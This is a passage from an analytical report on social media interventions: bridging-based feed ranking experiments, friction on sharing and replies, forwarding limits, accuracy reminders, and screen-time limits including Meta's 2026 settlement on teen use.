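| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
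| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, but only two are significant on their own, and the data cannot show that any ranking worked better than another. The two significant results are also less convincing because the team tested five rankings. A strict correction for five tests would lower the significance threshold from 5 percent to 1 percent, and neither result would pass.

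Add News selected posts by their source, so its result is not evidence that judging bridging from the text works. The two Jigsaw rankings judged the text, and together they reduced polarization by 0.029 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. Diverse Approval is the closest to bridging-based ranking as its advocates describe it, but it had the smallest estimated effect. That may be due more to GPT-4o-mini's guesses than to the idea itself, because the researchers had not systematically checked whether the model could predict what Republicans and Democrats would value.

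The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues equate this with about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization. But the average gap was 40 points, so it shrank by less than 4 percent. Taken alone, this result is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11-point change was in warmth toward the other party only, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

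About half of the improvement in the polarization measure came from people feeling cooler toward their own side. That may be healthy for someone whose loyalty had become blind, but most people would not call it bridging. Neither the cooling nor the slight warming toward opponents was statistically significant on its own.

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The team found no significant effect on well-being, empathy toward the other party, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. Add News did not improve news knowledge, although its designers intended it to. The team also found no effect on anger, sadness and other reactions measured by questions in the feed, though relatively few people answered them.

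Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Average use on a desktop browser was only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X, so use fell by about 7 percent on Facebook and 11 percent on Reddit and rose by about 11 percent on X. Across all three platforms, it fell by about 2 percent, which was not significant.

The combined figures for time may not describe all five rankings. The supplement gives nearly identical numbers for the two Jigsaw rankings alone, and a simple average of the five estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes. This may be an error, or the statistical model may have relied mainly on the two rankings that started first. The individual results still support the more important finding that a less divisive feed need not reduce use of every platform. The ranking called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic raised time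 on X by almost half a minute a day.

People reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, when asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something bad for the world or had an experience that affected them negatively. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may simply be unpleasant, and admits that the team never properly tested the rankings with users beforehand. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced posts from accounts people followed. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is more promising because it reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience.

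### How much a browser extension can show

The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. Just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. People estimate their own use badly, and some of that time went to other apps, but the experiment probably still changed only a small part of what most participants saw. Its small effects therefore do not show that changing all of it would have small effects.

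Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because the new ranking would reach phones. That is a safe prediction, although nobody knows whether ten times the exposure would have roughly ten times the effect. They also expect people who became less hostile to share less hostile material, and creators to adapt, but the experiment could not test either prediction.

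Many participants dropped out. In its preregistration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*), the team planned for about 15,000 people at the start and at most 12,000 at the end. More than 17,000 installed the extension, but many removed it within days, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Some had not understood when they would receive the $5 for each follow-up survey.

These losses probably did not cause the main result. Everyone kept their normal feed for at least two weeks after joining, so the new rankings could not have influenced who lasted the first week. People in the new-ranking groups were also as likely as the control group to complete a later survey. The losses do make it harder to say whom the results represent. The participants used desktop computers more than most people do, about 62 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all were willing to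 let researchers record their feeds.

The result also depends partly on who is in the analysis. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X during the first two weeks, the effect on polarization fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The smaller sample may explain the loss of significance, but the effect may also have come mainly from X, where Piccardi and colleagues found theirs. In a commentary on the Piccardi study, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about Facebook may not hold for TikTok, and that findings about Twitter from four years ago may not apply to X today, according to Beckwith's summary in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*. Time spent on Facebook and X changed in opposite directions, which supports their point.

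Software problems also weakened some of the rankings. The system that labelled new posts for Challenging Stereotypes was broken from around 12 January until 28 January, so participants were getting old posts while they answered the final survey.

Together, the two field experiments make it likely that changing the tone of a feed can slightly change how people feel about the other party. They provide no evidence yet that it makes people less willing to support political violence or undemocratic behaviour, and Jia and colleagues found no such change in their experiment either.

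### What classifiers get wrong

In tests, Jigsaw's nuance classifier picked the more nuanced of two comments 88 percent of the time. But Stray and colleagues found that it mostly responded to length, so they dropped it. Longer comments in the test data were presumably often the more nuanced ones, which would explain the high score. A platform that used the classifier would have tended to promote longer posts whether or not they were nuanced. The team also removed classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language because they flagged too many constructive comments.

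Errors of this kind can be unfair to particular groups. People rated the training comments, so a model that copies their judgments will also copy their ideas of what respect sounds like. Posts written in a blunt style or an unfamiliar dialect may reach fewer people even when nobody in the conversation finds them rude. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between Democratic and Republican readers, but that doesn't show that the classifier demoted the two parties' posts equally often or equally fairly.

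Even a perfectly accurate classifier could penalise the wrong posts. Jigsaw defines moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration toward people or institutions that seem to violate the author's ethical standards, and many reports of police violence or corruption fit that description. The nine negative classifiers all have fairly small weights, and the weight on moral outrage is among the smallest, so outrage alone would rarely move a post far down the ranking. But Kreiss and McGregor fear that efforts to reduce polarization will quieten protest movements, and penalising moral outrage realises that fear. Ranking insults and threats lower without penalising moral outrage would be a better compromise, and someone should test whether it reduces polarization as much.

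Judging facts is even harder. One of the eight attitudes in Jia and colleagues' scheme is biased evaluation of political facts, and GPT-4's ratings of it matched the researchers' on only 56 percent of posts. Newer models would probably do better, but rating a post about a disputed claim would still require judging which side's account of the facts was biased.

### Writers who learn the formula

The people who wrote posts in these experiments had no reason to write for the classifier, but people posting on a platform that used one would. A campaign could ask a chatbot for twenty versions of an attack, score them all and publish the one with the highest score. That post might open with a personal story, ask a question that sounds curious and express sympathy for the people it is about to blame. The angry post in the table above already gets a high bridging score this way.

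Some of this adaptation would be welcome. If politicians replaced insults with reasons to reach more people, bridging would be working as its advocates hope. But they might instead express the same contempt in a milder tone. A text classifier is easier to fool this way than Community Notes, because a writer controls every word of a post but can't easily control how opponents react to it.

A platform could therefore use the text score only while a post is new, and rely more on reactions from both sides as they come in. This would solve the problem of slow approval without letting wording alone decide a post's reach. The platform could also keep its weights secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the ranking for bias, and determined writers could still learn much about the weights by trial and error.

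### Whether to tell users

Recruits to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were told that the researchers would "make small changes to which content you see on social media", but not what the changes were or that one aim was to alter how they felt about the other party. Withholding this is defensible in an experiment that people have agreed to join and can leave, since knowing the aim could affect their answers. A platform has no such excuse for permanently changing everyone's feed in secret, even with good intentions. In the EU, it would also have to explain the main parameters of its ranking.

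Telling users that their feed is reordered could make them less willing to accept it. In Jia and colleagues' mock feed, people who saw warnings over hostile posts were much more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech than people whose feed moved the posts down. Jia and colleagues count this in favour of moving posts down. But people with the reordered feed did not know it had been reordered, so their lack of concern is weak evidence of what they would think if they knew. A warning on every hostile post is also far more intrusive than a general explanation in the settings, which these experiments did not test.

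Members of the Challenge team are now working on GreenEarth, open-source software that would let Bluesky users choose or build feeds of this kind. People who choose such a feed will know its purpose, and most will already want less hostility, so the results may not carry over to a platform that makes the ranking its default.

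## Friction on sharing and posting

A platform can also make posts slightly harder to share without changing its ranking. Most apps let people share a post with a tap or two, and friction adds a question, a warning or a limit to that step. Several large platforms have tried this.

### How a small cost reduces spread

Suppose each share of a post leads to R further shares on average. The original share leads to R shares in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total has a simple form:

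expected total shares = 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

Now suppose that a prompt makes everyone 20 percent less likely to share.

| R without the prompt | Total shares | R with the prompt | Total shares | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 64% |

The same prompt hardly affects a post that only a few friends share, but it removes nearly two thirds of the shares of a post that spreads widely. If each share leads to an average of 1.1 more (R = 1.1), the post keeps spreading until there are no new people to reach. The prompt lowers R to 0.88 and the total to about 8 shares.

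The formula simplifies how real posts spread. It counts all shares equally, but a share by an account with a million followers reaches far more people than one by an account with fifty. It also assumes that R stays the same from round to round and that nobody finds another way to pass the post on.

*Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* describes simulations using 37 false or misleading news articles that had spread on Twitter. Even when friction made people 75 percent less likely to retweet an article from the moment it appeared, exposure among those likely to believe it fell by at most 16.5 percent on average. In the formula, the same cut lowers R from 0.9 to 0.225 and total shares from 10 to 1.3. The simulated effect is smaller partly because large accounts posted many of the articles themselves, so their followers could see them without any retweets.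 A ranking change that showed the posts to 75 percent fewer people reduced exposure by 68 percent.

### Prompts to read, comment or reconsider

There is an obvious case for asking people to read an article before they share it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links and found that people shared about 75 percent of forwarded links without clicking on them. In the run-up to the 2020 US election, Twitter asked users to read a linked article before quoting the post, according to the technology site Input. Twitter gave no separate figure for this prompt in its account of its election measures.

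In a related change from October 2020, people who pressed the retweet button first saw an invitation to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a quote tweet. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23 percent and quote tweets rose by 26 percent, while the two combined fell by 20 percent. Quote tweets had therefore made up only about 6 percent of shares before the change. For every 100 of those earlier shares, Twitter lost about 22 retweets and gained fewer than two quote tweets.

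Twitter ended the prompt on 16 December 2020 because it had not produced the thoughtful commentary the company wanted. Of the additional quote tweets, 45 percent contained a single word and 70 percent had fewer than 25 characters. Many users also did not realise they could still retweet without a comment, according to Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment*. This confusion may explain part of the fall in sharing.

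The prompt didn't improve what people wrote, but it probably slowed sharing. The size of the effect is uncertain because Twitter mentions no control group and the weeks around a presidential election were not typical. The company also didn't say whether sharing fell more for false posts than for true ones.

People who care about a message can get around friction that applies to only one way of sharing it. When Twitter disabled retweets on one of President Trump's posts, supporters began quoting the post instead, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter’s policy against election-related misinformation in action*.

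TikTok uses a more selective prompt, for videos that fact-checkers can't confirm or refute. It puts a banner on the video saying so, and anyone who tries to share it sees a reminder and has to choose between "cancel" and "share anyway". In a test, the rate of sharing fell by 24 percent and likes by 7 percent, according to Gina Hernandez, a TikTok product manager. The banner could affect both actions, but the reminder appeared only when people tried to share, so the larger fall in shares suggests that the extra step had more effect than the banner.

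These are also a company's own figures, and the announcement doesn't give the size or length of the test, or the number of videos that later turned out to be false. A prompt on an unverified video will sometimes slow the spread of a true report from the scene of an event. That delay is reasonable if fact-checkers quickly remove the banner once they confirm the video.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

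WhatsApp encrypts messages, so it can't rank them or send them to fact-checkers as Facebook can with public posts. A limit on forwarding works regardless of a message's content. The app once let people forward a message to up to 256 chats. In 2018, after false rumours about child abductions led to lynchings in India, it began testing a limit of five chats there and 20 elsewhere. Fortune (2019) reported that WhatsApp was extending the five-chat limit worldwide.

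In April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, WhatsApp went further and let people send a "highly forwarded" message to only one chat at a time. The limit was meant to give accurate information time to catch up with misinformation, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020).

Forwarding had fallen by 25 percent after the earlier limit of five, according to the International Institute of Communications' *WhatsApp limits message forwarding* (2020). Two weeks after the stricter limit, the number of highly forwarded messages was down 70 percent, WhatsApp said in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). That is a large drop, but the limit directly restricts the forwarding that WhatsApp counted, and the figure doesn't measure how many of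 the lost messages were false.

A limit of five chats still allows very fast spread because each chat can be a group. Suppose someone forwards a rumour to five groups of 100 people, and 1 percent of the members forward it in turn. Each sharer then leads to five more sharers on average (5 × 100 × 0.01), far above the threshold of one below which a cascade dies out. A limit of one group reduces the figure to one, which is right at the threshold. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why the stricter rule may have mattered more.

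In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested the earlier limits with an epidemic model. They built networks from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linking two groups if they shared a member. A simulated user who saw a message might forward it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit. Lower limits slowed the spread about tenfold, but a sufficiently viral message still reached everyone.

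Delaying a message can help even if it eventually gets through. About 80 percent of the images Melo and colleagues tracked lasted no more than two days, so people may lose interest in a delayed message before it spreads far. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2020) that a delay also gives fact-checkers more time to find a "vaccine".

Limits on forwarding might even increase the proportion of messages that are true without anyone checking them. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, cite a model by Jackson and others in which people sometimes distort a message as they pass it on. In the model, limiting how many times or how widely people could forward messages raised the ratio of true to false ones. This argument applies better to rumours that people retell in their own words than to images,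 which people usually share unaltered.

### Prompts to reconsider hostile replies

The most careful published test of friction by a platform concerned replies rather than shares. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, ran a six-week randomised experiment with 219,052 Twitter users and reported it in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021). When someone in the treatment group tried to send an English reply that a classifier judged offensive, Twitter showed them the text again and let them edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. In an earlier sample, human raters had agreed with the classifier on about 95 percent of such replies.

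People sent 69 percent of the prompted replies as they were, cancelled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive than before, 60 were just as offensive and three were more offensive. Many people only replaced a few letters of a swear word with asterisks.

Over the six weeks, people in the treatment group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4 percent fewer than the control group's 6.20. This reduction is smaller than the share of prompts that led to an improvement (about 17 percent), partly because Twitter limited prompts to two a day. The average person in the treatment group got about two prompts in all. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

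People who had seen a prompt were also 4.3 percent less likely than the control group to write a second reply that qualified for one, and 12.9 percent less likely to write a fifth. Slightly fewer of the replies they received were classed as offensive, 2.9 percent rather than 3.1 percent. These effects are small, but random assignment makes them much more credible than Twitter's figures on quote tweets.

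People cancelled about 11 percent of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share each time after that, so Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing its wording and design from time to time. Those changes add to the prompt's cost, but it is still much cheaper than having staff review every reply.

### Accuracy reminders

An accuracy reminder asks people to think about whether news is true, often before they see anything they might share. It is based on the idea that many people share false headlines because they aren't thinking about accuracy, not because they don't care about it.

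In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 experiments that their own group had run with a total of 26,863 people. Accuracy prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10 percent relative to the control group. The analysis included every relevant study the group had done, whatever its result, which removes one common source of bias. But participants only said in a survey what they would share.

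*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the effect across the same number of experiments as a 72 percent increase in "sharing discernment", the difference between how willing people are to share true and false headlines. The two figures are compatible because a small fall in false sharing produces a large percentage increase in discernment if people start out nearly as willing to share false headlines as true ones.

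Field tests have found smaller effects. Hause Lin and colleagues studied reminders that Facebook showed as advertisements in an experiment with 33 million users. Misinformation sharing fell by 2.6 percent among users who had shared it before, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*. In a Twitter experiment with more than 157,000 users, it fell by up to 6.3 percent among those who had shared misinformation before and saw at least one advertisement.

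In the cascade formula, a 2.6 percent cut would lower R from 0.9 to about 0.877 and total shares from 10 to about 8. That would be a good result for an advertisement. However, the Facebook study measured behaviour for only an hour after people saw the reminder, and the calculation holds only if everyone in the chain has seen one recently. Lin expects larger effects from reminders that reach more people over longer periods, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with the fading effect of reply prompts.

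Newer experiments have tried stronger messages. In *Good news or bad news?*, high school students read a warning that positive stories were especially likely to be false. They became much less willing to share misinformation and slightly less willing to share true information. The paper defends this tradeoff on the grounds that misinformation does more harm. The warning could also teach students to distrust good news, so platforms would do better to test a neutral version first.

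*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) studied people who had already chosen to share a piece of disinformation. After an existing type of prompt, 77.9 percent still shared it, compared with 69.8 percent after a prompt to take another person's perspective and 66.3 percent after a distraction. Because everyone in this comparison had initially chosen to share, the sharing rate could only fall, and some people might have changed their minds if asked again without a prompt. The differences between the prompts are more informative and suggest calming people down may work better than the usual warnings.

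According to *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, nudges that barely disturb users are unlikely to cut sharing by much more than 20 percent without a breakthrough in psychology or information literacy. The paper recommends combining modest nudges with other measures, such as temporarily slowing posts that spread unusually fast. Nobody knows how well reminders work on the small number of people who share misinformation constantly.

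In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation to test whether reminders would change public debate. Their model, fitted to five years of Italian Twitter data, has one stage for what people see and another for what they retweet. When reminders cut retweets of untrustworthy sources by 10 percent, the average user retweeted 0.3 fewer posts a month, but the separation between the audiences of different politicians and news outlets did not change. A chronological feed reduced that separation in every run.

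The comparison favours the chronological feed, because the feed changed what people saw from every account, while the reminders affected only untrustworthy accounts. The model also assumes that people never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before. Its main lesson is that accuracy reminders, which were not designed to bring separate audiences together, do so poorly.

### A feed without reshared posts

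Friction reduces sharing by a modest amount. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a Facebook experiment on how removing reshared posts altogether affects individual users. Randomly chosen American users got a feed with no reshares for three months around the 2020 election. The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta that tested chronological feeds, and it drew on about 23,000 consenting users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

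Reshares normally made up about a quarter of what people saw. The R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* reports that without them, the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. People saw much less political news, clicked on fewer partisan stories and reacted to fewer posts. They also saw more uncivil content, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. Guess and colleagues expected polarization to change but found no significant effect on it or any other political attitude they measured.

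However, people whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news. Andrew Guess explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all of it leaves people less informed on balance. This is the best evidence that indiscriminate friction has a downside.

Like the test of chronological feeds, this experiment changed only what some users saw, so it can't show what would happen if everyone shared less. Friction shrinks a cascade only if it affects many of the people who pass a post along, and here posts spread as usual until they reached a participant's screen.

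### True news, urgent news and the right to share

General friction is attractive mainly because nobody has to decide what is true. A forwarding limit treats both parties alike and works in any language, even on rumours that no fact-checker has seen. It also costs very little to run, unlike professional fact-checking or the volunteer notes attached to posts on X.

But friction applied to all posts also slows true ones, which are far more common. The Twitter data behind the simulation of 37 false articles also covered 102 true ones. People had about 492 million potential exposures to the true articles and 16.5 million to the false ones. A measure that cut both by 10 percent would prevent about 30 exposures to true news for every exposure to false news. The articles were all trending stories, so the ratio may differ for other stories, but a platform would need to consider the false ones extremely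 harmful to accept this tradeoff.

In a computer model by Jahn and colleagues, friction that blocked reshares at random reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. Quality rose only when the simulated users also learned from the interruption and began choosing posts for quality instead of appeal. If they always learned, blocking a tenth of attempted reshares raised average quality by more than a third, and blocking more didn't raise it further. But the model assumes this learning and doesn't test whether it would happen in real people. Jahn and colleagues propose testing short quizzes about a platform's rules. These would irritate people more than a reminder would, so they would be worthwhile only if people learned from them.

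Applying friction only to posts that are likely to be bad is a better way to limit the damage to true news. Platform staff at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had found that posts passed along long chains of shares were especially likely to be of low quality. WhatsApp targets such posts with a stricter limit on highly forwarded messages. The stricter limit doesn't affect rarely forwarded messages, such as family photographs, and no one has to read a message to apply it.

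Urgent news is harder to protect from friction. A flood warning or a correction of a dangerous rumour may be forwarded many times for good reason. A platform could exempt messages from emergency services, but it would then have to decide who qualifies. In these cases, prompts that people can dismiss are safer than limits because they delay an urgent message by only a second or two.

Critics may also call friction paternalistic. That criticism applies more to limits on a person's own scrolling time than to limits on sharing, because sharing affects everyone who receives the post. Jahn and colleagues add that this kind of friction is transparent, unlike designs that trick people into choices they didn't intend. Showing a prompt by mistake is much less intrusive than deleting a post by mistake, since the writer can still send the post. Hard limits deserve more scrutiny, particularly where people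 rely on a messaging app to organise protests or get news their government suppresses.

Friction also works better on people who share on a whim than on paid campaigners, who can dismiss every prompt and forward the same message to one chat after another. This is acceptable as long as campaigns depend on ordinary users to spread their messages, but friction does little about a false story that a politician posts directly to millions of followers.

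## Friction on scrolling and time spent

Friction can slow watching as well as sharing. People often decide whether to carry on when they reach a stopping point, such as the last page of a newspaper or the credits of a television episode. Most large apps have removed these stopping points, and American and European authorities are now trying to restore some of them.

### How feeds lose their stopping points

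Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video, so people keep watching unless they decide to stop. Notifications bring people back to the app after they have put their phones down.

A designer can restore a stopping point by ending the page after a set number of posts, adding a break, limiting daily use or making the app slower to open. In an invented example, a person on an endless feed has a 2 percent chance of leaving after each video, so they watch 50 videos on average (1 ÷ 0.02). If the feed pauses after every 20 videos and 30 percent of the people who reach a pause leave, the average falls to about 31. If people get used to the pause and only 5 percent leave, the average climbs back to about 45, so the pause has little effect.

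Time limits differ mainly in how hard they are to override. Users can dismiss a soft limit, such as a message after an hour with a button to keep watching. People choose other limits in advance, for example by deciding in the morning that an app will lock after 30 minutes that day. A default limit applies to everyone until someone changes it, and a child may need a parent to do that. A default limit can also be soft, like TikTok's daily prompt for teenagers.

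### Why people might want less than they choose

The main argument for these limits is that people choose things in the moment that they would reject on reflection. Economists often attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later consequences.

Suppose that watching another half hour of videos at midnight would give someone 10 units of enjoyment but take away 15 the next day through tiredness. On reflection, it isn't worth it (10 − 15 = −5). But if at midnight the person gives the next day's tiredness only 60 percent of its full weight, the half hour seems worthwhile (10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1). The morning before, the enjoyment and the tiredness were both in the future, so the person discounted them equally and would have decided against watching (0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3). Someone who knows they do this has a good reason to set a limit in the morning.

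A delay before an app opens works differently, by adding a small inconvenience immediately. If waiting subtracts 2 units, the midnight total drops from 1 to −1, and the person closes the app. If a friend's urgent message made opening it worth 20 units, they would still wait (20 − 9 − 2 = 9). A short delay therefore mostly prevents use that people barely want, while a hard limit also blocks use they want a lot.

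This argument is attractive because nobody else has to decide how much scrolling is too much. But it depends on the judgment people make in the morning being the better one, and people can be too strict with their future selves. A limit that someone keeps for weeks is better evidence of what they want than a resolution they make once.

### What happened when people set their own limits

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested the argument in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. For 12 weeks in 2020, they tracked participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Using the tool was optional and earned no reward, yet the group's use of these apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.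 People without self-control problems would have had little reason to set limits.

The researchers also offered a random group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after they ended, and by 12 in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using these apps is partly a habit, so cutting back now makes it easier to use them less later.

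Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. Unlike the 16 percent fall, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during a pandemic, so the two figures may not apply to everyone.

### Opening delays, autoplay and page ends

The phone app one sec makes people wait for about a breath when they open an app they have chosen to use less, and then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36 percent of their attempts to open the chosen apps. By the sixth week, they were making 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57 percent.

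These users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, so their own resolve may explain part of the fall. A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the components individually. A button to give up on opening the app had the strongest effect, and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to reflect did not. This suggests that the many break reminders that consist mostly of a message may not work well.

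Turning off autoplay also reduces viewing, at least on Netflix. Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76 American users in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*. Without autoplay, people watched significantly less per day and had shorter sessions. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay did more harm than good. The effect may be smaller on short-video apps, where people already swipe to the next video themselves.

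Stopping points can also annoy people. In *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer made some of their 30 participants react to each post before they could see the next. Those participants remembered the posts much better than the ones with an endless feed, but most found the design frustrating. Ending a page every 20 or 50 posts would interrupt people far less.

### TikTok's daily prompt

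The best-known soft limit had almost no effect. TikTok shows teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day, and they can choose to continue. In TikTok's tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR reported on in October 2024. The drop was 1.4 percent, compared with 16 percent in the experiment with self-set limits.

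The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the adults in that experiment volunteered and chose their own limits, while TikTok's teenagers hadn't asked for one. But the documents suggest that TikTok didn't expect much from the prompt. One of its measures of success was whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent.

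Stronger limits can do more, but many people don't keep them. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block all mobile internet on their phones for two weeks. Attention, mental health and well-being improved on average, but only about a quarter of the participants, all of whom had agreed to try the block, kept it in place for at least ten of the fourteen days.

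### When heavy use is wanted

*TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, an unofficial summary of the company's position on a proposed EU law, reports TikTok's argument that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm. TikTok has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right that an hour spent learning to cook differs from an hour of videos about self-harm. Scientific American (2026) also reports evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it. That doesn't show that moderate use improved their well-being, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that all time on social media is harmful.

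In *"I Don't Even Remember What I Read"* (2022), Baughan, Zhang and colleagues gave 43 Americans a modified Twitter app. Some participants described getting lost in the feed as a pleasant break, while others slipped into it unintentionally and felt they had wasted their time. Labels marking posts people had already read were among the changes that reduced this absorption. These labels work rather like the end of a page, with the advantage that someone who is enjoying the break can continue.

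The objection is therefore strong against a hard limit imposed on adults, but weak against a pause or a limit they set themselves. Lawmakers already accept more restrictions for children, but a two-hour limit will still stop some teenagers who are using the time well.

People who reach a limit can also open another app. Instagram users who got a chronological feed in the 2020 election experiment spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The limits in *Digital Addiction* covered several apps at once, which made them much harder to avoid by switching than a limit on one company's apps would be.

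### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta (2026) made a similar point when it accepted court-enforced limits for teenagers, saying the protections would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. The concern is reasonable, though shared limits would also spare Meta from losing teenagers to its rivals.

The settlement ended a lawsuit in which states accused Meta of designing features that encouraged compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. A federal judge in California entered the judgment on 26 August 2026, about a week into the trial, and it took effect the next day. Meta denies the allegations. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas reached a separate deal, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

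PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. They become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under comparable rules:

| Term for users aged 13 to 17 | Initially | If all three rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour per app and 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
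| Duration | 5 years | Up to 10 years |

Officials have described the stricter daily limit as one hour, but a teenager who split their time evenly between Facebook and Instagram could still spend two hours a day on them.

Only a parent can lift these default limits, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A parent who loosens a setting must choose whether the change lasts for the day, a week, 30 days or until someone reverses it. Temporary exceptions are sensible because they let a parent allow one late night during the holidays without ending the limit for good.

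Before the two hours are up, Meta must show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use and a "productive pause" at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) calls the interruption after 15 minutes a mandatory pause, but the agreement requires only a clear and conspicuous notice. The interruptions must become longer or more prominent as they go on, which may help keep teenagers from tapping through them automatically.

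Meta must also mute most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. It will hide like counts by default and block teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Infinite scroll remains, and autoplay stays on unless someone switches it off. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that parents can require autoplay to stay off. Few people change default settings, so most teenagers will probably still have autoplay on.

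The limit has other gaps. Messaging doesn't count towards the two hours, which makes sense because a teenager may need it to arrange a lift home. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count either, so a teenager locked out of short videos could watch long ones all evening. Meta must not suggest switching to long videos when a teenager reaches the limit, and it must try to identify teenagers who use several accounts.

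Some teenagers will pass as adults. By August 2027, the targets allow Meta's age checks to misclassify up to 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and up to 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults, if Meta uses a commercially available method. The targets are looser for methods Meta builds itself. If Meta hasn't assessed a user's age within 14 days of the user opening an account, that user will get the teenage settings.

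A two-hour limit will also not affect lighter users. The teenagers in TikTok's tests averaged less than two hours a day even before the prompt, so if Meta's users are similar, the limit will mainly affect those well above the average. They are probably the right group to target, but average use may fall only modestly.

The pauses and the 15-minute notice are due in late December 2026, and the daily limit and night block are due by late February 2027. An independent auditor will receive data on how the pauses perform, including separate figures for teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. The auditor must publish summaries, though the first is unlikely before late 2027.

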